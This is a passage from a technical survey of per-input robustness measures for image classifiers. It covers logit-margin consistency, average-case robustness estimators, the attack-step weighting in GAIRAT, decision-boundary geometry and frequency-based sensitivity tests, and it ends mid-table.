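Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the logit margin and the boundary distance *d* put them in the same order:

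$$d(x_1)\le d(x_2)\iff m(x_1)\le m(x_2)$$

They proved that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting non-robust inputs perfectly with a threshold on the logit margin. A model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, there is a threshold λ such that the inputs with a logit margin of at most λ are exactly those within ε of the boundary.

To prove sufficiency, take any finite set of inputs and a budget ε. Among the inputs within ε of the boundary, pick the one farthest from it and set λ to that input's logit margin. Every other input within ε is at least as close to the boundary, so by consistency its margin is at most λ. Every input beyond ε is farther from the boundary than the chosen one, so its margin is above λ.

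For necessity, suppose the model is not margin-consistent. Then some input *x₁* is farther from the boundary than another input *x₂*, but its logit margin is no larger. If the budget equals the distance from *x₂* to the boundary, *x₂* is non-robust and *x₁* is robust, but any threshold high enough to flag *x₂* also flags *x₁*.

An inconsistent model can still allow perfect detection at one budget, though not at every budget. In an invented example, four inputs have distances of 3, 6, 10 and 14 (in units of 1/255) and logit margins of 0.9, 0.6, 2.5 and 3.1, so the margins put the two closest inputs in the wrong order. At a budget of 8/255, a threshold of 1 still separates the inputs correctly because both misordered inputs are non-robust. At 4/255, no threshold works because the non-robust input has a larger margin than one of the robust inputs. Perfect detection at a single budget requires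 only that every robust input have a larger margin than every non-robust one.

### The test on 32 robust models

No trained network is perfectly margin-consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 32 adversarially trained models come, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated the L-infinity boundary distances with FAB, without limiting the perturbation size. The close agreement with AutoAttack described earlier supports the distances near 8/255, but it does not show whether distances elsewhere are in the right order.

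They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect margin consistency, and 0 means no relation. The values ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and 30 of the 32 models reached at least 0.68. At 0.75, a typical value on CIFAR-10, the rankings agree on the order of 87.5% of pairs.

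They then used the logit margin to detect non-robust images, those within 8/255 of the boundary. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so random guessing gives 50%. The false positive rate is the share of robust images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the non-robust ones. The table shows a typical model, the model with the highest correlation, and the two exceptions.

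| Model | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and others (2023) | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and others (2020) | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |

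Suppose 600 of 1,000 images are non-robust. With the typical model, the detector catches 570 of them and wrongly flags 93 of the 400 robust images. Of the 337 images it passes, 30 are non-robust, or about 9%. With the Ding model, it passes only 100 images, and 30 of those are non-robust. The detector is good enough for deciding which images should get a slower check, but an image that passes is not guaranteed to be robust.

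A model's robust accuracy doesn't reliably predict its margin consistency. The Xu model is one of the most robust in the test, while a CIFAR-100 model with 19% robust accuracy has a τ of 0.83. The result also isn't limited to CIFAR images under the L-infinity norm. Ten CIFAR-10 models trained for L2 robustness had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80. On 1,000 ImageNet images, five models had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78, with AUROCs between 91% and 96%.

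Margin consistency also reduces the computation needed to estimate robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random subset of 500 test images, found the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced robust accuracy on it, and applied that threshold to the whole test set. In most cases, 300 images were enough for an average error below 2 percentage points. The estimates for the two exceptions were inaccurate.

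### Learned pseudo-margins

The Ding and Xu models both come from training methods designed to directly increase the distance between the training images and the boundary. This may contribute to their poor margin consistency but does not fully explain it, since an L2 model from Ding's method has a correlation of 0.66. Unequal spacing of the class weights explains little of it, since using the exact feature distance raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for the Ding model and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the Xu model.

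To recover the ranking from a model's features, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict boundary distance from those features. They used 5,000 training images whose distances they had estimated by attack, and held out 1,000 of them for validation. They call the network's output a pseudo-margin.

| Model | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
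|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Ding | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| Xu | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Xu | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The features therefore contained information about distance that the logit margin did not. The repair helped, but neither model reached the level of the other 30. It also requires running thousands of attacks in advance, though each new image then needs only one pass and a small extra calculation.

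*RRISE* (2026) applies a similar idea to randomized smoothing. It trains a network to predict the result of the many noisy passes that smoothing normally needs. It then uses conformal calibration, a statistical correction based on held-out examples, to turn the prediction into a conservative lower bound on the probability of the top class. The method estimates the smoothed classifier's certified radius, not the original model's boundary distance.

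### Why the ranking usually holds

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the feature extractor is locally an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor κ. This needs to hold only in directions perpendicular to the boundary. If *x′* is the boundary point nearest to the image *x*, then *h(x′)* is the boundary point nearest to *h(x)*, and

$$\|x-x'\|=\kappa\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|$$

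The boundary distance is then κ times the feature distance, which under equal spacing is proportional to the logit margin.

They tested the two links separately. The boundary distance correlated with the distance between the features of an image and those of its closest known adversarial example. That feature distance in turn correlated with the logit margin. Both results fit the hypothesis, but a feature extractor that distorts distances while preserving their order could also produce them. For the ranking to be reliable, the factor κ must also be similar for all images. An extractor that stretches distances tenfold around one image and twofold around another is an isometry near each, but the ranking can still be wrong.

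Limiting how fast the logits change does not guarantee that a model is margin-consistent. If the logit margin changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then it is at most *L* times the boundary distance. This sets a maximum for the margin at each distance but no minimum above zero. With *L* = 10, images at distances 0.02 and 0.05 can have margins of up to 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. Their actual margins could be 0.18 and 0.1, which would rank the images in the wrong order.

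Very long training might also weaken margin consistency. If training continues well after a network classifies all its training images correctly, the features of each class tend to converge towards a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same logit margin, so the margin could not rank them. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and Ngnawé and colleagues left its effect for later work.

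### Undefended models and attacked inputs

All of these results come from adversarially trained models. Undefended models have almost no robust images at the usual budget, so one could flag every image without needing a score. For example, the undefended networks that Asante and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A much smaller budget would divide the images into robust and non-robust ones, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test whether the logit margin can distinguish them on undefended models.

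Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a related task, detecting images that someone has already attacked. Their detectors use the fact that a limited perturbation can produce only a limited margin for the wrong class. If *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the logits, the attacked image *x + δ* satisfies

$$m(x+\delta)\le\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2-m(x)$$

An attacker must use part of the perturbation to cancel the original margin *m(x)*, and only the rest can build a margin for the wrong class. A detector can therefore refuse images with suspiciously small margins. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, one version of this detector refused 93.6% of clean images. When the network was adversarially trained, the detector refused 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of attacked ones.

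The inequality also points to a weakness of the logit margin as a live monitor, which receives an image only after any attack has taken place. Ngnawé and colleagues found that adversarial examples from FAB had tiny margins. For the typical ResNet-18, 99% of them were below 0.06, well under the detection threshold of 11.04, so the monitor would flag them. But FAB searches for points just across the boundary, and an attacker with some of the budget left can push the image further into the wrong class, where the margin is larger. The attacker has the most room to do this when the clean image had a small margin, as the most vulnerable images typically do. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get past the threshold.

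### Cancer slides and foundation models

In 2026, two groups also used logit margins in training, one for cancer slides and one for large pretrained models. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) classified microscope slides of a lung cancer into five growth patterns. They cut 143 slides into 203,226 patches and trained networks to combine the features of a slide's patches into one prediction. They gave slides with small logit margins extra weight in training. Two additional loss terms separated the classes and preserved finer differences between tissue patterns.

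The accuracy of their best network, a ResNet-101, rose from 91.73% to 95.89%. On slides from a different dataset, the best result was 80.1%, from a ResNet-50 that had scored 94.80% on the original collection. They also report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation as evidence of margin consistency, but these correlations are between the logit margin and the distance in feature space. Equal spacing alone would make that correlation exactly 1, however easy the network was to attack. They did not measure boundary distances with attacks, so it is unknown whether the slides with small margins are the easiest to attack.

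In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied correct but fragile predictions in language models and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They count a correct prediction as fragile when its margin, the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, falls inside a buffer. Since margins differ between models and tasks, they set the buffer separately for each one, at the 25th percentile of the margins on perturbed validation examples. For predictions that are wrong or inside the buffer, they record how much probability goes from each correct answer to each wrong one, and they penalise recurring patterns during training.

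They added this penalty to three training methods for three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests. The perturbations were typing errors, distracting text and changes of format. In all 18 comparisons, the models gave less probability to wrong answers near the boundary. Accuracy on the worst-performing answer option rose in 16 of them, in one case from 26.67% to 36.09%. But the perturbations were not chosen by searching for the most damaging change, as an attacker would.

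The CLIP experiment, on three image datasets, did use such a search, a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. The penalty again reduced the probability assigned to wrong answers, but average accuracy under attack changed by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy on the worst class stayed at 0% for textures, reached at most 0.33% for pet breeds, and remained near 5% for Caltech101, a set of everyday objects.

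## Measuring the region around a point

Boundary distance gives no information about any direction except the shortest one, so two inputs at the same distance can have very different surroundings.

Suppose an input lies 0.5 from a single flat decision boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 to each of its coordinates. As in randomized smoothing, only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, so the input keeps its label with a probability of Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1), or about 0.84.

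Now add a second boundary 0.5 away on the opposite side. The boundary distance is still 0.5, but the noise can cross in either direction. The input keeps its label only if the component stays between −0.5 and 0.5, which has a probability of 2Φ(1) − 1, or about 0.68. The number of boundaries and the angles between them both matter:

| Boundaries, each 0.5 away | Probability of keeping the label |
|---|---|
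| One | 0.84 |
| Two at right angles | 0.71 |
| Two on opposite sides | 0.68 |
| Ten, all at right angles to one another | 0.18 |

In all four cases, an attacker needs an L2 perturbation of just over 0.5.

The noise in this example is much larger than the attack. In *n* dimensions its L2 length is close to σ√*n*, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5 × √3072, or about 28. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to any given boundary, so it doesn't affect whether the noise crosses it. Noise with a total length of 0.5 would almost never cross a flat boundary 0.5 away.

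Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argued for this reason that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is a poor measure of robustness to accidents such as measurement errors. They compared this distance with robustness to noise on Iris, a set of flower measurements, and Ionosphere, a set of radar readings. For each test point, they found the nearest adversarial example and calculated what fraction of 10,000 noisy copies kept the original label. The two scores ranked some points differently, and their agreement depended on the size of the noise. Once a point was far from the boundary, extra distance barely affected its robustness to noise.

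The noise can also differ from input to input. Scher and Trügler trained a network to predict poor visibility at Graz airport from ten weather variables. They modeled the uncertainty of each input separately, using ten alternative estimates that the weather data included for each hour. Most predictions were almost certain to stay the same under this uncertainty, and none had a probability below 0.5 of staying the same.

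### Average-case robustness and the cost of sampling

The average-case robustness of a classifier at an input *x* is the probability that random noise of a stated size leaves its prediction unchanged. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, it is

$$p_\sigma(x)=P\left[\hat{y}(x+\eta)=\hat{y}(x)\right],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Randomized smoothing uses this same probability to calculate a certified radius. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, proposed it as a score for individual inputs. They compare two inputs that both have adversarial examples within the budget. The model correctly classifies 99% of the region around one input but only 1% of the region around the other. Robust accuracy counts both as failures, although almost any random change would fool the model on the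 second.

The simplest way to estimate this probability is the Monte Carlo method, which involves running the model on *M* noisy copies of the input and calculating the share that keep the original label. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*). For *p* = 0.84, it is about 0.037 with 100 copies and 0.0037 with 10,000.

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula. Estimating a share does not require covering the whole region, just as an opinion poll does not require asking everyone. Scher and Trügler expected sampling to fail for large inputs because no practical number of samples can cover a high-dimensional region. Sampling has trouble with rare failures, however. If noise changes the prediction once in 100,000 times, 10,000 copies will usually show no change, and many very robust inputs will tie at a score of 1.

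Han and colleagues found that their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks needed about 10,000 copies per image for the estimate to stabilize. Scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way takes 100 million passes through the model.

### Estimating average-case robustness from gradients

To avoid most of this work, Han and colleagues started with a linear classifier, for which the distance *dᵢ* to the boundary with each rival class *i* has an exact formula. Noise moves the input across that boundary if its component toward the boundary is larger than *dᵢ*.

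With several rivals, adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary can overstate the probability of losing the label, because noise can cross more than one boundary at once. Noise crosses each of the two boundaries at right angles in the table above with a probability of 0.159, for a total of 0.317. But it crosses both with a probability of 0.025, which the sum counts twice, so the true probability of losing the label is 0.292. The overlap depends on the angle between the boundaries, and ranges from zero when they are on opposite sides of the input to complete when they coincide. CIFAR-10 has nine rivals for each predicted class, so correcting the sum for every possible overlap would take 511 terms.

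Han and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the noise crosses none of the boundaries. Divided by σ, the noise components towards the different boundaries jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, in which the correlation between two components is the cosine of the angle between their directions. If *R* is the table of these cosines and *C* is the number of classes, then

$$p_\sigma(x)=\Phi_R\left(\frac{d_1}{\sigma},\dots,\frac{d_{C-1}}{\sigma}\right)$$

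Here Φ_R is the probability that every component stays below its limit. A noise vector that exceeds several limits is counted only once. This probability usually has no simple formula, so software estimates it by sampling. But for CIFAR-10 the sampling is in 9 dimensions instead of 3,072, and it doesn't require running the network.

For a neural network, the "Taylor" estimator replaces each *dᵢ* with the score gap divided by the length of its gradient at the input. DeepFool computes the same distances in its first round but uses only the smallest. The "MMSE" (minimum mean squared error) estimator first averages the score gaps and gradients over a few noisy copies of the input, so its linear approximation fits the region the noise reaches, not just the input.

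The earlier toy example, with *g* = 2 − *x₁* − *x₂²* and an input at (0, 0), shows how the Taylor and MMSE estimates differ. With σ = 1, the score gap at the input is 2 and the gradient has length 1, so the Taylor estimate is Φ(2), or about 0.98. Averaging over the noise reduces the gap to 1, because *x₂²* has a mean of 1, while the average gradient still has length 1. The MMSE estimate is therefore Φ(1), or 0.84. The true probability is about 0.79. Averaging corrects most of the error, but using more noisy copies can't remove the rest, because the approximation is still flat and the boundary is curved.

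On a CIFAR-10 network, Han and colleagues found that the MMSE estimator came closest to the Monte Carlo result and the Taylor estimator was nearly as close. Both were more accurate for small noise. The MMSE estimator also worked over a wider range of noise for networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, which makes them more nearly linear around each input. The softmax probability of the predicted class was a poor substitute because, like the logit margin, it ignores how quickly the scores change around the input.

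The speed advantage depends on how the sampling is run. The table gives the time a GPU took to score 50 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.1.

| Method | Noisy copies per image | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 6 s | 2 s |
| Taylor | none | 2 s | under 1 s |

MMSE was about 200 times faster than Monte Carlo without batching and about 17 times faster with it. Batched Monte Carlo with 1,000 copies took 4 seconds, and its standard error is at most 0.016. Monte Carlo is therefore nearly as fast for a rough ranking, and curved boundaries do not bias it.

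Han and colleagues also found that images with low average-case robustness tended to have dull colours and an object similar in colour to its background, while those with high scores were bright and had strong contrast. To check this, they took the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring images of each CIFAR-10 class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. It was right on 92% of held-out images, compared with 58% when they formed the groups by softmax probability. They conclude that average-case robustness is better than softmax probability at identifying images vulnerable to noise. However, the test shows only that the groups look different. It did not measure how often noise changes a prediction, and it used just 50 held-out images.

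The scores also differed between classes. The CIFAR-10 network was much more robust to noise on frogs than on airplanes, and a network for clothing images was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers.

### Counting attack steps

Another possible score is the number of steps an attack takes to fool the model. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used this count as a proxy for boundary distance because it takes little compute, and Nayak and colleagues used step counts in a later experiment. The 2020 method, GAIRAT, gives more weight in adversarial training to images that are easy to attack. It is based on the premise that even a large network cannot fit every attacked image. As training progresses, more images become hard to attack, and they would otherwise outweigh the few that are still easy to attack.

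For each training image, GAIRAT runs *K* steps of PGD, usually ten, and counts the number of steps κ at which the prediction is still correct. It then weights the image's loss by

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 in each batch of images. With λ = 0, an image that the model already misclassifies gets a weight of almost 1, an image that resists five of ten steps gets 0.5, and one that resists all ten gets about 0.00005. All images have equal weight for the first part of training, when the boundary is still far from its final position.

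The count is only loosely related to distance. With the usual step size and budget, four steps in the same direction reach the limit of the budget. An image with a count of 8 isn't twice as far from the boundary as one with a count of 4, because PGD used the extra steps to search within the same budget.

In the first results, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues reported 57.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. Accuracy without an attack fell by only about one percentage point.

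Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, raised two objections to the step count. First, it takes only a few whole-number values. With a limit of ten steps, all images that survive get the same score, whether they are truly robust or PGD narrowly failed. Second, it depends on the path the attack takes, so the same image can count as robust under one search and fragile under another. In their example, the loss on an image stopped rising after about 14 steps, and PGD had still not fooled the model after 50. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at the 15th step.

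They proposed using the model's probabilities instead. Their score is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, usually calculated on the attacked image. It varies continuously and depends only on the point where the attack ends. The table shows the accuracy of a large network on CIFAR-10 under three attacks, as they reported it. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images.

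| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.43% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| The same, weighted by step count (GAIRAT) | 58.74% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| The same, weighted by probability margin | 58.86% | 51.26% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 54.88% | 56.18% | 53.40% |
| TRADES, weighted by probability margin | 57.40% | 56.20% | 53.90% |

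GAIRAT gained 9 percentage points under PGD but lost 8 under AutoAttack. The probability margin avoided most of this loss, but with standard adversarial training the result was still slightly worse than with no weighting. The inaccurate step counts are therefore only part of the problem. Putting most of the weight on a few images seems to make a model look more robust to PGD than it is, even when a better score sets the weights.

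Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the loss in PGD. This reduced GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%, but it made PGD weaker against a model with standard adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps hardly affected GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps would not have exposed the problem, which Hitaj and colleagues attribute to a subtle form of gradient masking. In the final version of their paper, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks.

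### How the boundary surrounds an image

Step counts and average-case robustness each summarize the region around an input with one number. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured that region directly for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed the prediction. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, and repeated this until they had 50 directions.

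If an image had only one flat boundary near it, this search would end after the first direction. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to a flat boundary, so every direction at right angles to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Each additional short perturbation means that the boundary bends around the image or that another class is nearby.

The search found all 50 directions for every image. The distance to the boundary grew sub-linearly with the number of directions, increasing most over the first few. Paiton and colleagues also tested random combinations of the directions and found that the boundary was usually close along these too, but sometimes much farther away. This contradicts an early theory that adversarial examples are isolated points.

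The next table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks when a perturbation can follow only the first direction or only the tenth. Without perturbation, the standard network was 95.25% accurate and the adversarially trained network was 90.83% accurate.

| L2 budget | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
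| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

At the usual budget of 0.5, an attack along any of the first ten directions always succeeds against the standard network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy at this budget rises from 65.4% for the first direction to 84.47% for the second, so an attacker who misses the best direction will often fail.

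Like all distances found by attacks, these are upper bounds. For the random combinations, Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, which could be more than half of the directions for the standard network. The omitted boundary points are probably farther away than average, so the boundary may be farther away for random combinations than the results suggest.

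Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. The curvature of a boundary at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 images, at the boundary points in the first ten directions. Near the images, the adversarially trained network had much lower curvature than the standard one. A larger architecture gave similar results on ten images, and the training method affected curvature more than the architecture did. The networks in these tests used a smooth activation function because curvature depends on second derivatives, which are undefined at the corners of ReLU units.

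Methods that approximate the boundary as flat, such as DeepFool and the estimators of Han and colleagues, are more reliable when the boundary is flatter. The boundaries of both networks curved more in the attack directions than in random ones. A flat approximation that works well for random noise can therefore be inaccurate in the directions an attacker searches.

### Which measure fits which threat

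Suppose input A lies 0.4 from one flat boundary, and input B lies midway between two boundaries, 0.5 from each. An attacker who knows the model and has an L2 budget of 0.45 can change its prediction on A but not on B. This attacker only needs to cross the nearest boundary, so boundary distance is the right score.

Noise with σ = 0.5 reverses the order. A keeps its label with probability 0.79 and B with probability 0.68. For faulty sensors or bad cameras, average-case robustness is the better score if the assumed noise resembles the real noise.

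Attackers with a limited search fall in between. An attacker who can submit only five noisy copies, and needs just one to succeed, fools the model with a probability of 0.70 on A and 0.85 on B. Most real attacks are less random than this. For example, whether the Boundary Attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries depends on the nearest boundary, how many other directions lead to a boundary, and the attack's own search rules. A step count reflects the combined effect of these factors, but only for the attack and settings that produced it.

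## Measuring reliance on high-frequency features

Boundary distance and average-case robustness measure how large a change must be to alter the prediction, but not which details of the image the prediction depends on. Researchers study this dependence by removing some frequencies from images or by adding patterns of a chosen frequency. They first used these tests to describe whole models, averaging over many images, and later adapted some of the tests to score single inputs.

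### Filtering tests

The simplest test is to filter an image and check whether the model still classifies it correctly. Haohan Wang, Xindi Wu and colleagues did this with the Fourier transform in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). The Fourier transform resembles the DCT but uses complex numbers to record the strength and position of each wave pattern. They arranged the coefficients in a grid with the lowest frequency at the centre and drew a circle of radius *r* around it. The coefficients inside the circle give the low-frequency image, and the rest give the high-frequency image.

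Haohan Wang and colleagues showed eight CIFAR-10 photographs, each split into low-frequency and high-frequency versions at *r* = 12. To a person, the low-frequency versions look almost the same as the originals, while the high-frequency versions look nearly empty. A ResNet-18 classified all eight high-frequency versions correctly and all eight low-frequency versions incorrectly. The researchers selected these photographs to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is.

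In a second experiment, they trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on complete photographs. Guessing would give 10%.

| Radius *r* | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

The networks trained on high frequencies reached at least 93% accuracy on their training images but were close to chance on complete photographs. This could be because fine detail contains little information about the class, or because the low frequencies, which were absent from their training images, disrupted their predictions.

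Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this problem by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, networks given only high-frequency detail that people can barely see reached over 50% accuracy. With severe low-pass filtering, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was still over 30%. Fine detail therefore contains a lot of information about the class, at least in ImageNet photographs.

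*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on recent image encoders, networks that turn images into features that other systems use. For each encoder, a linear classifier learned from 16 filtered images per class. When the images kept only frequencies of at least 32 cycles per image, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 56.1% for DINOv3 and 49.5% for DINOv2, which learn from images alone. It was 44.7% for SigLIP and 36.7% for CLIP, which learn to match images with text. The way an encoder learns thus seems to affect how much fine detail its features retain.

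Retraining a classifier on filtered images measures how much information those images contain, but not whether a classifier trained on ordinary photographs uses that information.

### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how a model responds when someone adds a pattern of a single frequency. Yin and colleagues take a wave pattern *U* with one frequency and orientation and an L2 length of 1. They scale it to a chosen length *v*, give it a random sign *r* of +1 or −1, and add it to the image:

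$$\tilde{x}=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

They repeat this for each position (*i*, *j*) in the frequency grid and record the model's error rate over many images. Colouring each position by its error rate gives the heat map.

On CIFAR-10, they used patterns of length 4 and 1,000 test images. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest ones. A noise-trained ImageNet network showed the same trade-off.

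The added patterns were much larger than the usual L2 attack budget of 0.5, so the maps show the effect of large disturbances. They don't always predict a model's robustness to natural disturbances. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy in the thickest simulated fog was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for an ordinary network. Fog and noise can look entirely different even when they have the same strength at every frequency.

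### Boundary distance within a frequency band

A heat map tests fixed patterns. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, instead searched for the shortest successful perturbation that uses only certain frequencies. If *S* is the set of all perturbations made from those frequencies, the boundary distance within the band is

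$$d_S(x)=\min\{\,\|\delta\|_2 : \delta\in S,\ \hat{y}(x+\delta)\neq\hat{y}(x)\,\}$$

For a linear classifier, this is the score divided by the length of the part of *w* that lies in the band. In the earlier example, *w* = (3, 4), the score is 8 and the boundary distance is 1.6. If the two coordinates are the low and high DCT coefficients, a low-frequency perturbation needs a length of 8/3, or about 2.67, to reach the boundary, and a high-frequency one needs 8/4 = 2. Both are longer than 1.6 because the shortest perturbation uses both frequencies.

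For neural networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a version of DeepFool that can move only within the band. They ignored the limits on pixel values because they wanted to locate the boundary, not produce realistic images. Like DeepFool's distances, theirs can be well above the true ones.

They first checked the method on artificial data with 100 dimensions. The two classes differed in a single direction, and the other 99 contained only random noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to separate the classes perfectly. They then measured distances for 1,000 points.

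| Directions the perturbation could use | Median distance |
|---|---|
| The useful direction only | 2.50 |
| All 99 directions at right angles to it | 12.36 |
| Three random directions at right angles to it | 102.0 |
| Three random directions out of all 100 | 27.90 |

The boundary was much closer in the useful direction than in any other. The distance of 102.0 shows that the network had become almost insensitive to directions that carried no information. The distance fell to 12.36 when the search used all 99 directions, because a search over more directions finds shorter perturbations. Distances for different frequency bands are therefore comparable only if the bands contain the same number of coefficients.

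The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. Three random directions nearly always overlap a little with the useful one, so the distance drops from 102.0 to 27.90 and the contrast shrinks. On real images, distances differed across DCT directions but not across random ones, which suggests that the DCT's frequencies line up reasonably well with the features that networks use.

On MNIST and ImageNet, networks had short distances at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even, which suggests the network used information from the whole frequency range.

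This pattern might come from the networks' design instead of the data. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image by flipping its grid of DCT coefficients horizontally and vertically. The flip loses no information. It would turn a two-pixel image with values 0.6 and 0.4, for example, into one with values 0.6 and −0.4. They trained new networks on the flipped images. For MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, although the new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. The data therefore largely determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to. On CIFAR-10, the swap had little visible effect because the distances were already similar across frequencies.

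They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images from which they had removed everything outside the lowest 16 by 16 DCT coefficients. This network had very long boundary distances at high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. The ordinary network had thus been sensitive to high-frequency detail that it mostly didn't need to classify the images.

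Band distances and heat maps can give different impressions of the same kind of model. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues found ordinary networks least sensitive at the lowest frequencies, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the boundary closest. The difference probably comes from DeepFool's search, which can combine several broad waves into the most damaging pattern, while a single broad wave mostly makes parts of the image lighter or darker. Yin and colleagues also plotted only the central part of the ImageNet frequency grid, so the highest frequencies in their map were well below the highest in the images.

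### Flipping frequency

Flipping frequency applies the filtering test to one image at a time. Nayak and colleagues define it as the frequency band whose removal first changes the model's prediction when they remove bands from the highest downward. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the model's prediction on the original image.
2. Compute the DCT of each colour channel.
3. Set the coefficients in the highest remaining band to zero.
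4. Transform the result back into pixels and run the model on it.
5. If the prediction is the same as in step 1, return to step 3. If it has changed, the band just removed is the flipping frequency.

With *x*≤*k* for the image that keeps only bands 1 to *k*, and *x*≤0 for a blank image, the flipping frequency is

$$F(x)=\max\{\,k:\ \hat{y}(x_{\le k-1})\neq\hat{y}(x)\,\}$$

A high score means the prediction depends on fine detail. The comparison uses the model's original prediction rather than the correct label, so the score is also defined for misclassified images.

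In an invented example, the model labels a CIFAR-10 photograph "cat". Band *k* contains the coefficients for which the larger of the row and column numbers is *k*, so there are 32 bands. Keeping the first *k* bands retains the *k* by *k* corner of the grid with the lowest frequencies.

| Bands kept | Coefficients kept per channel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 | 1,024 | Cat |
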